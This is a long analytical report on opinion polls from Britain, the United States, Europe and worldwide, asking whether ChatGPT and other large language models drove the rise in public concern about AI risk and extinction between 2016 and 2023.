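# Did large language models cause the rise in public concern about AI risk between 2016 and 2023?

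## What is being asked, and the dates that matter

Public concern about AI risk is how worried ordinary people, rather than specialists, say they are about serious harm from artificial intelligence, which can range from lost jobs to human extinction. Existential risk, the most severe kind, is the possibility that AI kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently without control over its future.

The polling firm YouGov has tracked British opinion on the likely causes of human extinction since 2016. In mid-2023, it reported a sudden rise in the share of people choosing AI (YouGov, 2023). ChatGPT had come out about six months earlier and may have caused some or all of the rise, but so far the only evidence for this is the timing. To test it, we need to know what the polls measured, which language models existed at the time, and how many people could use them.

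### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, adjusting the numbers after each prediction to make the correct word slightly more likely. The trained model writes by producing a likely next word, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, an early LLM trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way, though nobody had trained it for those tasks.

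A model with only this training is awkward to use because it continues text, and an answer is only one of many plausible continuations of a question. So developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. For ChatGPT, as OpenAI (2022) explains, people first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the chatbot towards replies that the second model scored highly.

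OpenAI attributes the abilities of GPT-4, a later model, mainly to the first stage of training; the second stage steers them. The model underneath ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the public saw it, so the November 2022 release was largely a free and convenient way to use existing technology.

### Concern, awareness and salience

Pollsters measure at least three things that get reported as "public worry about AI", and only one of them is worry.

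Concern here means the share of people who say they are worried about AI when surveyed. In a typical question, from the Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question doesn't specify a harm, so a person thinking of automated phone menus and a person thinking of extinction can give the same answer. Other questions do specify one. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

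Awareness is how much people say they have heard about AI, regardless of their opinion of it. Pew measures it by asking, "How much have you heard or read about AI?"

Salience is whether AI comes to mind unprompted, or ranks high when people have to choose among threats. The classic test is the question in Gallup's *What do you think is the most important problem facing this country* (2018), which is open-ended, with no list of answers to pick from. CBS News says of the same question in its own polling that the replies are diverse and sometimes hard to categorise, but that they capture what is on people's minds. A person who is quite worried about AI when a pollster raises it, but never thinks of it otherwise, adds to concern but not to salience.

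The British extinction series falls between an open question and a direct question about AI. YouGov (2022) let people pick up to three threats from a list that included nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid, the bees dying out, and robots and AI. Unlike an open question, the list reminds people that AI is a candidate. The limit of three also makes the threats compete, so a war or an epidemic can push AI out of somebody's top three even if that person worries about AI as much as before. Rethink Priorities (2024) removed the reminder by having about 1,450 British adults write in their own three likely causes of extinction.

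Measuring a rise in any of these requires asking comparable people the same question at different dates. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found few polls that track AI opinion consistently. They also drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies, in which 88% of questions covered what people know or believe about AI and only 4% covered how they feel about it. Even good series sometimes change their wording. In 2021 Pew asked its concern question about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and from 2022 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The change is probably harmless, but it falls between the readings that would be most useful to compare.

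### When the worry began, and when it spread

People often confuse the question of when specialists began to worry about AI risk with the question of when that worry spread to the public. The specialists were mainly in the AI safety field, which consists of the researchers, institutes and funders who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. They were making the case for concern years before GPT-2 existed, and an open letter on AI, a public statement with many signatories, appeared in January 2015. This history largely answers the question about specialists but is very little help in dating the spread of public concern.

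When concern about AI risk began and when it spread to the public are separate questions, and confusing them produces bad arguments. An idea can circulate in a small community for a decade before anyone else has a reason to care about it, so the 2015 letter does not rule out ChatGPT as a cause of later public alarm. Nor do the 2023 polls show that fear of AI originated with chatbots, since a chatbot can bring an old argument to a new audience.

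### Four releases

All four models in the table came from OpenAI, a San Francisco company. The relevant difference between them is who had access to each one.

| Model | Release | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | Researchers and programmers able to run a small version themselves; OpenAI held back the full model |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Developers whom OpenAI let in on request; tens of thousands by March 2021 |
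| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | The general public, free of charge; 1 million users in five days and an estimated 100 million a month by January 2023 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a cap on use; developers from a waitlist; people testing Microsoft's Bing chatbot |

In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared "malicious applications", then released larger versions in stages (OpenAI, 2019). The model's own makers were publicly worried that people would misuse it, for disinformation among other things. This should not count as an early example of the fear that AI will end humanity.

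GPT-3 had no public website where people could try it. OpenAI released it as a private beta that developers had to request access to, and removed the waitlist only in November 2021, and only for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). GPT-3 reached more people indirectly. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications used the model and that it produced 4.5 billion words a day, so many people must have read its text inside a search tool or a game, though few would have had reason to know it.

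The number of people knowingly using a language model grew more than a thousandfold with ChatGPT, judging by OpenAI's count of developers and the estimate of 100 million users by analysts at the bank UBS. Even so, most people were not users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) puts adoption at around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, more than two and a half years after the launch. Anyone who became worried in early 2023 may well have done so without ever using a chatbot.

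GPT-4's release date is less exact than the table suggests. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the release on 14 March, but Microsoft confirmed that people trying the new Bing had already been using the model for up to six weeks (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded*).

"Before language models" and "before ChatGPT" are different cut-offs, three years and nine months apart. A 2018 poll predates both, while a 2021 poll falls between them, when language models could write fluent prose but hardly anybody outside the industry had used one. Direct experience of language models is therefore a poor explanation for any rise in public concern between 2019 and 2022, though news about them could still have had an effect. The relevant cut-off is late 2022 for the public and 2019 or 2020 for specialists, who read the papers and had access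 to the models.

### Three answers and what each predicts

If language models drove the rise, polls and news coverage should be roughly flat until late 2022 and jump after that. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) is close to this view. It found that interest in AI on Twitter rose dramatically after ChatGPT's release, and it credits ChatGPT with bringing AI much closer to the general public. But interest is closer to awareness than to concern. The surge also coincided with a burst of posts about cryptocurrency, which suggests that some of it was promotion.

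If the rise predates language models, it should be well under way by 2019. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites earlier research that points this way, finding that public interest in AI grew after 2009, along with both optimism and concern. To support this answer, evidence has to show concern increasing over time. Finding that many people were already uneasy about AI in 2015 would not be enough, because a high but steady level of unease would not explain a later increase.

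Both may also be partly true. In that case, the early rise and the late jump should differ observably. Concern might have risen slowly, by a few points, before 2022 and much more steeply afterwards. People might have worried about jobs at first and extinction later. Or different people might have become concerned each time, say close followers of technology news first and everyone else later. Almost any upward curve will fit "a bit of both", so this answer is only worth holding if the two parts can be told apart.

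If the extinction list alone showed no change before 2022, that would be weaker evidence of steady concern than it would seem. Someone whose worry about AI had grown from slight to moderate might still have put nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic ahead of it, so their answer would not have changed. That is a reason to compare a measure of concern with a measure of salience before concluding that concern did not grow.

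### Why a rise after ChatGPT need not come from ChatGPT

YouGov ran the two polls on either side of the British jump about fifteen months apart, in February 2022 and in the middle of 2023. In mid-2022 Google's language model LaMDA set off a public argument about whether an AI could be sentient. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) treats that episode as the moment the topic entered the public spotlight, some months before ChatGPT. In September OpenAI opened DALL·E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, to everyone; it already had more than 1.5 million users (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). After ChatGPT came GPT-4, the open letter of March 2023, and a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov's own write-up mentions both the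 chatbots and the extinction warning as background to the jump, but two polls cannot show how much each contributed.

These causes are also not independent. ChatGPT could have raised concern directly, by unsettling people who tried it, or through the press, by giving editors a reason to run stories about AI. It could also have raised concern through experts, if some of them signed warnings in 2023 because of what the new models could do. In that case the warnings would themselves be an effect of language models, so ChatGPT and the warnings would not be competing explanations. But experts might have spoken up anyway as the field advanced, and the press might have listened. To judge whether language models caused the rise in concern, we need to know what would have happened to public opinion without ChatGPT and its rivals. No country offers a clean comparison, because news of the chatbots reached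 even places where people could not use them.

The word "AI" may also have changed meaning for respondents, even when the wording of a repeated question stayed the same. Dreksler and colleagues note that some people connect AI with robotics, and they expect this could change as the public encounters tools like ChatGPT. A respondent may have pictured a humanoid robot in 2016 and a chat window in 2023.

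More closely spaced polls help with some of this. Pew asked Americans its concern question in November 2021, on 12–18 December 2022, and from 31 July to 6 August 2023 (and was still asking it in June 2026; Pew Research Center, 2026). The December survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, when the chatbot was already in the news but most people had not had time to try it, so it serves fairly well as a "before" reading. The next survey came less than eight months later, about half the gap between YouGov's polls, but GPT-4, the March letter and the extinction statement were all released in that time.

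## Polls on whether AI could end humanity

YouGov's British extinction series has two questions that include AI. In the top-three question, people pick up to three likely causes of extinction. In the planning question, they consider the same threats one at a time and say whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for them. The percentage for AI rose on both questions between 2016 and 2023. Nearly all of the rise on the top-three question came after early 2022, but nearly half of the rise on the planning question came before then.

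### The British series

The first wave surveyed 1,581 people on 11–12 September 2016, according to Clive Field's *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes*, an entry in the polling database British Religion in Numbers. YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 people on 21–23 January 2022. The 2023 wave surveyed 2,076 people on 31 May and 1 June, according to Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events*.

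| YouGov, Great Britain | September 2016 | January 2022 | May–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Among the three likeliest causes of extinction** | | | |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| **Government should have a plan for it** | | | |
| Robots or AI | 27% | 43% | 64% |
| Nuclear war | 76% | 79% | 88% |
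| Climate change | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| A pandemic | 73% | 84% | 87% |

The 2016 planning figures for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are YouGov's 2022 results minus the changes since 2016 that it reported that year.

In January 2022, about as many Britons wanted a plan for AI as for a solar flare (46%), and a third opposed having one. By June 2023, about as many wanted a plan for AI as for volcanoes and tsunamis (64%) or asteroids (62%).

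In both 2022 and 2023, YouGov found that only around one in ten Britons expected a human extinction event in their lifetime, even though more people saw AI as a possible cause in 2023.

### How much of the rise came before ChatGPT

On the top-three question, AI gained 12 points between 2016 and 2023, 2 of them (a sixth) by January 2022. On the planning question, it gained 37 points, 16 of them (43%) by January 2022. YouGov repeated the survey in February 2022 and got 44% for AI on the planning question, which would put the gain by then at 17 of the 37 points.

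The early period lasted more than five years and the later one only about fifteen months, so the yearly rates matter as well as the total changes. The top-three share grew by roughly 0.4 points a year before 2022 and 8 points a year afterwards, about twenty times faster. Support for planning was already rising substantially before 2022, by 3 points a year, and then rose by 16 points a year, about five times faster.

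Both calculations probably understate how much of the increase came before ChatGPT, which was released nine months into the fifteen-month gap between the February 2022 and mid-2023 waves. They count any increase during those nine months as "after", although ChatGPT could not have caused it. There is no British poll from autumn 2022 that would show how large that increase was.

### Why support for planning rose earlier

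People can want a plan for a risk without considering it one of the likeliest causes of human extinction. In January 2022, 72% of Britons wanted a plan for the bees dying out, while 16% put it among the likeliest causes. Someone who stops regarding dangerous AI as science fiction, and starts thinking a few civil servants should consider it, will change their answer on planning but may not rank AI among their top three causes. Worry that grows gradually should therefore show up in the planning figures years before it shows up in the rankings.

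Some of the disagreement between the two questions is arithmetic, since a share near zero has little room to move in percentage points. Comparing odds (the share who gave an answer divided by the share who did not) corrects for this. After January 2022, the odds of picking AI as a top-three likely cause multiplied by 2.7 and the odds of wanting a plan for it by 2.4, so the late rise was about the same size on both questions. Before 2022, they multiplied by 1.4 and 2.0 respectively. On this scale, the early period accounts for about a quarter of the rise on the first question and a bit under half on the second. The gap between the questions is smaller in odds than in points, and what remains comes from 2016 to 2022.

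Competition from other threats may explain a little of that. Between 2016 and 2022, climate change gained 11 points on the top-three question and nuclear war gained 5, which left fewer picks for AI. In the January 2022 tables, people who had voted to leave the European Union were nearly twice as likely as Remain voters to pick AI (9% against 5%), but they were no more likely to want a plan for it (40% against 44%). Among Remain voters, 58% had used one of their picks on climate change, against 31% of Leave voters.

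But crowding can't have been severe. The picks in that poll add up to 203%, so people who had an opinion used about 2.4 of their three choices on average, and many had one left over. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war had risen 18 points to 61%, but every other cause was effectively unchanged, including AI at 7%.

A general wish for planning probably explains more. Between 2016 and January 2022, support for planning rose by 11 percentage points for pandemics, 6 for climate change and 3 for nuclear war. Covid-19 had given Britons an obvious reason to want their government better prepared for anything. Support for asteroid planning helps to check this explanation, since nothing about asteroids had changed. YouGov reported that more than half of Britons already wanted an asteroid plan in 2016, and 57% did in 2022, so support rose by at most 6 points.

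Between 2016 and January 2022, support for planning rose by an average of about 7 points for pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. If 7 of AI's 16 points in that period reflected the same general rise, 9 were specific to AI. After January 2022, support rose by 21 points for AI and by an average of about 3 for pandemics, climate change, asteroids and seismic disasters, which leaves 18 specific to AI. By this rough estimate, about a third of the AI-specific rise, 9 points of 27, came before ChatGPT. The general part of AI's early rise may have been larger than 7 points, because threats that started at 75% had less room to grow than AI, which started at 27%. Still, YouGov described AI's increase as the biggest single change on the planning question since 2016, at a time when hardly any of its respondents could have used a language model.

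### Whether 5% to 7% is a real change

A poll questions a sample, and two samples from an unchanged population will differ by chance. For the difference between two polls, the textbook standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p is the share giving the answer and n the number of people in each poll. With 5% of 1,581 and 7% of 1,747 this comes to 0.82 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 1.6 points, and a rise of 2 just clears it.

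In practice the case is weaker. YouGov publishes whole numbers, so the unrounded change could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. YouGov also gives some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which widens the margin of error. For an American poll in August 2025, YouGov (2025) reported a margin of 3.8 points, compared with 2.9 from the textbook formula. If the British margin widens in the same proportion, it becomes 2.1 points, which is larger than the reported 2-point rise.

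The 7% figure appeared twice, in January and February 2022, which makes a fluke less likely. The best guess is that there was a small real increase, but it is too uncertain to base an argument on. The other changes are well outside their margins of error. By the same textbook formula, the margin is 2 points for the rise from 7% to 17% and about 3 points for the early rise in support for planning, from 27% to 43%.

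### What the 2023 wave caught

YouGov began its 2023 interviews on 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. People were answering a question about human extinction in a week when newspapers were widely quoting experts who linked it to AI. This makes it very hard to separate ChatGPT's effect on the answers from the effect of the warnings, because the Ukraine result shows how much a few weeks of news can change answers to this question.

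A rise in concern driven by news does not necessarily fade; nuclear war was still at 55% more than a year after the invasion. Field lists a later British wave, a YouGov survey of 2,225 adults on 20–21 January 2025, that could show whether AI's 17% lasted, but his entry has no percentages. Shawcroft wrote about the results for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*. She reported that two thirds of respondents had picked nuclear war, but did not give the figure for AI.

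The nearest substitute is an American poll from August 2025, in which YouGov put the top-three question to 1,128 US citizens. In that poll, 16% picked robots or AI and 55% picked nuclear war, almost exactly the British figures from 2023. The poll covers a different country, and there is no earlier American reading to show a trend. Still, a level of 16% in an ordinary week more than two years later suggests that the British 17% was not purely the product of one week's headlines.

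### Monmouth's polls of 2015 and 2023

The longest comparison in the United States comes from two Monmouth University telephone polls, which asked adults how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) covers the first poll, of 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The second poll, of 805 adults on 26–30 January 2023, had a margin of error of 5.7 points.

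| Monmouth, United States | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | – | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | – | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | – | 54% | 56% |
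| Has heard a lot about recent AI developments | – | 12% | 35% |

The 1987 figures are from another firm, Cambridge Reports, which had asked the question about harm and good in the same words.

Worry that AI could end humanity rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023. This exceeds the polls' combined margin of error, which is 6.5 points, or nearly 8 if the 2015 margin needs the same allowance for survey design that Monmouth made in 2023. Most of the change was in the two most extreme answers, with "very worried" rising from 16% to 25% and "not at all worried" falling from 27% to 16%.

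Everything else stayed put. Americans in 2023 were no gloomier than in 2015 about jobs, quality of life or the overall balance of harm and good, and the share expecting more harm than good was within 2 points of its level in 1987. A general souring on AI would have moved those answers too. Whatever changed between the two polls had to do with extinction in particular, or at least with how powerful people thought the machines might become. (The margins are wide enough to hide a change of several points in the "flat" answers, though hardly one of 11.)

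Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 results are harder to compare because the 2023 poll added several questions before the one about human existence. These covered ChatGPT writing essays, students using it to cheat, and a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Considering whether AI needs that kind of regulation may have made respondents in 2023 readier to call it a threat.

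The poll cannot show when in those eight years the rise happened. Its second wave came two months after ChatGPT's release, when 60% of respondents had heard of AI products like it. The 11-point rise could have built up slowly from 2015 or come quickly in those two months. Unlike the British series, though, the poll can rule out GPT-4, the March open letter and the extinction statement as causes, because all three came after the second wave.

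Monmouth's breakdowns slightly favor a gradual rise in worry over a sudden one. If news of ChatGPT had produced the increase in two months, the people following AI news should have been the most worried. But in 2023, as in 2015, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. This evidence is weak because people who follow AI news differ in other ways. In 2015, only 28% of college graduates were worried, against 54% of people with a high-school education or less, and graduates were much more likely to have heard a lot about AI. Their lower level of worry could hide an effect of the news.

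One other American survey was conducted between the two Monmouth polls. In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults what would follow if machines could do almost all economically relevant work better than people. About 12% chose "extremely bad", the answer that mentioned possible human extinction. This figure isn't directly comparable with Monmouth's 44% and 55%, because Monmouth asked about worry and didn't offer a scale of outcomes. It does provide a baseline from before GPT-2, when a noticeable minority already took the idea seriously.

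### The American question since April 2023

YouGov began asking Americans about AI ending the human race in April 2023. In a poll of 20,810 adults, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions had primed respondents by asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoting the March letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 citizens, with those questions removed or moved to the end. Respondents first considered whether humanity might end at all, then rated AI alongside eight other threats, with the option of saying that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race.

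That is a good answer to the charge of priming, and it partly eases the worry about Monmouth's added questions. The responses on the eight other threats give context for the figure. Two thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic, and a quarter about an alien invasion. The last result suggests that people readily express concern when a pollster asks about a threat.

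Had concern simply tracked the spread of chatbots, it should have kept climbing from there. It fell:

- By late 2024 only 36% were concerned, in a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* summarises.
- In March 2025 the figure was 37%, and in June it was back up to 43% (a poll of 1,112 people with a margin of 4 points), as YouGov (2025) reported.
- By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, against 42% and 45% in 2023.

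The drop of ten points after April 2023 is too large to be sampling error, and it happened while chatbot use was growing fast. Most likely, news coverage peaked in April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 and the March letter, and part of the concern faded as coverage declined. Concern later recovered, but all of the net increase since 2023 is among liberals, and conservatives are about as concerned as they were at the start. Conservatives have access to the same chatbots, so something besides the technology must be determining who worries, most likely the politics that has grown up around it.

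People who use AI seem to worry more about it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. But users are likely to be younger, and in the same poll 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between users and non-users could therefore be largely due to age. The age pattern may itself be unreliable, because Monmouth had found the reverse three months earlier, with 46% of 18- to 34-year-olds worried and 61% of people aged 55 and over. Monmouth used live telephone interviewers and YouGov used an opt-in online panel, and the two methods apparently reached different kinds of young people. Until those results are reconciled, age is a weak basis for an explanation.

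### How wording changes the level

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported 63% earlier that month. Both figures are higher than the earlier 55% from Monmouth and 43% from YouGov, but differences in question wording could account for much of the increase.

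| What respondents did | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| Picked AI from a list, up to three choices | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% |
| Said they were concerned AI will end the human race | YouGov, US, June 2025 | 43% |
| Said they were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity | YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | 75% |

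The highest figure in these polls is eight times the lowest, though the polls are at most about two years apart. In Britain, the share of people naming AI was roughly twice as high in 2023, when they were given a list, as in 2024, when they weren't. A direct question gets a higher figure still, because people can be concerned about every threat at once. In April 2023, one in ten Americans was concerned about all nine threats. The figures also depend on whether a question says AI *will* end humanity or *could* pose a threat to it. The first is a definite catastrophe, whereas almost anything could pose a threat, and a threat to humanity need not mean extinction.

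People who say they are "concerned" may think the outcome is likely, or they may think it is unlikely but dreadful. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, though the median was about 15%. Someone who answers 1% can reasonably tell a different pollster that they are very concerned.

Naming a specific cause can also raise reported concern. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, which includes AI. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general category it belongs to. The effect looks small here. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports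 a separate survey that mentioned only "a technology", in which 41% were concerned that it would end the human race. That is close to the usual figure when the question names AI.

### Thinking extinction likely and ranking AI low

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and asked about likelihood, which avoids the ambiguity of "concerned". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

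Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their two main political concerns, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did rank AI that highly. That is about 7% of the voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity, compared with about 5% of other voters. Taken at face value, believing that AI will probably kill everyone makes almost no difference to how important a person thinks AI is. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and says opinion could then move quickly. It is also possible that many of the 27% do not hold the belief strongly, and agreed with a pollster about something they had barely considered.

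Even in mid-2023, extinction was a secondary worry about AI in Britain. When YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% mentioned its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. Six months later, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* described the answers as essentially the same.

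## Polls on general unease about AI

Few pollsters asked about extinction before 2023, but several already asked vaguer questions, such as how people felt about robots or AI in their lives and whether they expected good or harm from them. In these polls, unease grew at different times in different places. Europeans became less positive about robots between 2012 and 2017. Worldwide, opinion about AI hardly changed between 2019 and 2021. In the United States, unease was flat until December 2022 and then rose by 14 points in under eight months.

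### Europe's view of robots, 2012 to 2024

In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared three waves of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Interviewers spoke face to face with 80,396 people in 27 countries across the three waves. Three questions about robots in general made up an approval score from 0 to 9. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 9, how comfortable they would be with a robot doing particular jobs.

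| Eurobarometer | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 | April–May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General approval of robots (0 to 9) | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 | – |
| Comfort with a robot helping at work (0 to 9) | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 | – |
| Comfort with surgery by a robot (0 to 9) | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 | – |
| Agree that robots steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

The first two percentages on jobs come from Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*. The 2024 figure comes from the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), and the 2017 figure is the 2024 figure minus the change the Commission reported. By 2024 the survey statement referred to "robots and Artificial Intelligence".

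To judge how large the falls were, Gnambs and Appel divided each by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. For general approval:

(5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93 ≈ −0.21

Europeans' comfort with having a robot help them at work fell by 0.30 standard deviations between 2012 and 2017. If answers follow a bell curve, a European with average approval of robots in 2017 would have ranked at about the 42nd percentile in 2012, and one with average comfort at work at about the 38th. These shifts would be modest for one person but are large for the average of a whole continent. Studies that try to change people's attitudes move them by about 0.22 standard deviations on average and rarely by more than 0.33. Europeans' attitudes moved about that far in five years outside any experiment.

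Europeans' comfort with robots dropped most at work, and nine-tenths of that drop came after December 2014. Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly, as did comfort with driverless cars between 2014 and 2017, and general approval of robots stayed well above the middle of the scale. Gnambs and Appel suspect that news features and documentaries about robots replacing workers caused the drop, though they did not test this. The last row of the table complicates their explanation, because seven in ten Europeans already thought in 2012 that robots stole jobs, and that share barely grew while comfort at work was falling. Perhaps the same belief came to matter more to people as the arrival of robots seemed closer.

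The larger problem is that interviewers asked about robots. They described a robot as a machine that helps with everyday tasks without constant guidance, and gave a factory co-worker, a robot cleaner and search and rescue as examples. People hearing that description in 2017 were unlikely to think of software that writes essays. The Eurobarometer is therefore good evidence that unease about automation grew before large language models existed, but weaker evidence that unease about AI did.

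The trend did not simply continue. In 2024, well into the chatbot era, the share of Europeans who thought robots and AI steal jobs was 6 points lower than in 2017. The share who expected more jobs to be lost than created was down 8 points, to 66%, with falls in 25 of the 27 countries. The share with a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace was flat at 62%, although the Commission had changed that question's wording. The share who thought recent digital technologies were good for the economy fell 13 points, to 62%, but the Commission counted smartphones and video calls among those technologies.

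Europeans therefore became less hopeful about technology in general but also less afraid for jobs, which suggests that ChatGPT did not raise every kind of worry everywhere. However, the polls were seven years apart, so fear for jobs could have fallen a good deal by 2022 and partly recovered afterwards.

### Worldwide opinion before ChatGPT

The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) covered 125,911 people in 121 countries, the widest reach of any survey here. Gallup's interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

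In countries surveyed in both 2019 and 2021, the share of respondents answering "mostly harm" fell from 30% to 28%, and the share answering "mostly help" fell from 40% to 39%. OpenAI released GPT-3 between the two surveys, with no visible effect on these answers.

A flat global average could combine rises in some countries with falls in others, and 30% of respondents in 2021 had no opinion or did not know. The differences between regions were far larger than any change over time. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected it to mostly harm, while in Eastern Africa 22% expected mostly help and 51% mostly harm. Americans split almost evenly, with 32% expecting mostly help and 34% mostly harm.

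(An analysis of the 2019 wave by the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance (2020) put worry about harm in North America at 47%. Set beside the American 34% of 2021, that looks like a steep fall, but the two analyses may have treated people without an opinion differently, so the comparison is unsafe.)

Unease about AI was already common in 2019, before chatbots based on large language models became popular. Ipsos' *New Global Poll* (2019) found that 41% of 20,107 adults in 27 countries were worried about the use of AI, while 27% were not. The poll does not show whether worry was growing.

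### Pew's American series

Of the repeated poll questions on AI, the Pew Research Center's question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited was asked at the most useful times for this report. The results and dates below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the age figures come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Pew, US adults | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
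|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Concern was almost the same in December 2022 as thirteen months earlier. The 2021 question included a short explanation that AI programs learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. If those mild examples made a few respondents less concerned, the true change before December 2022 was even smaller. There is therefore no sign of a rise in the year before ChatGPT or of a jump in the first weeks after its launch. The whole increase came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023.

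The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points, but the question measures the balance between two feelings. Someone can move from "equally both" to "more concerned" by becoming more concerned or just less excited. In net terms, 10 of the 14 points came from the "equally both" group, so most of the people behind the rise were already concerned before their concern came to outweigh their excitement. If that group is counted as concerned too, the share of Americans at least as concerned as excited rose only from 84% to 88%.

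If opinion follows a bell curve, the US rise from 38% to 52% is a shift of roughly 0.36 standard deviations, only a little more than Europeans' loss of comfort with robots at work. The US shift took less than eight months, while the European one took five years.

Since August 2023 the total has stayed between 50% and 52%, a range within the margin of error, which was 1.8 points for the 2026 wave of 3,488 people. Chatbots became far more capable and widely used in those three years, with no net effect on this figure.

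### Young adults after 2023

Two opposite trends offset each other within that stable total. In the 2023 jump, concern rose by similar amounts in every age group, with increases of 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. This counts somewhat against the idea that trying a chatbot made people worried, because younger adults were more likely to have tried one and their concern rose slightly less.

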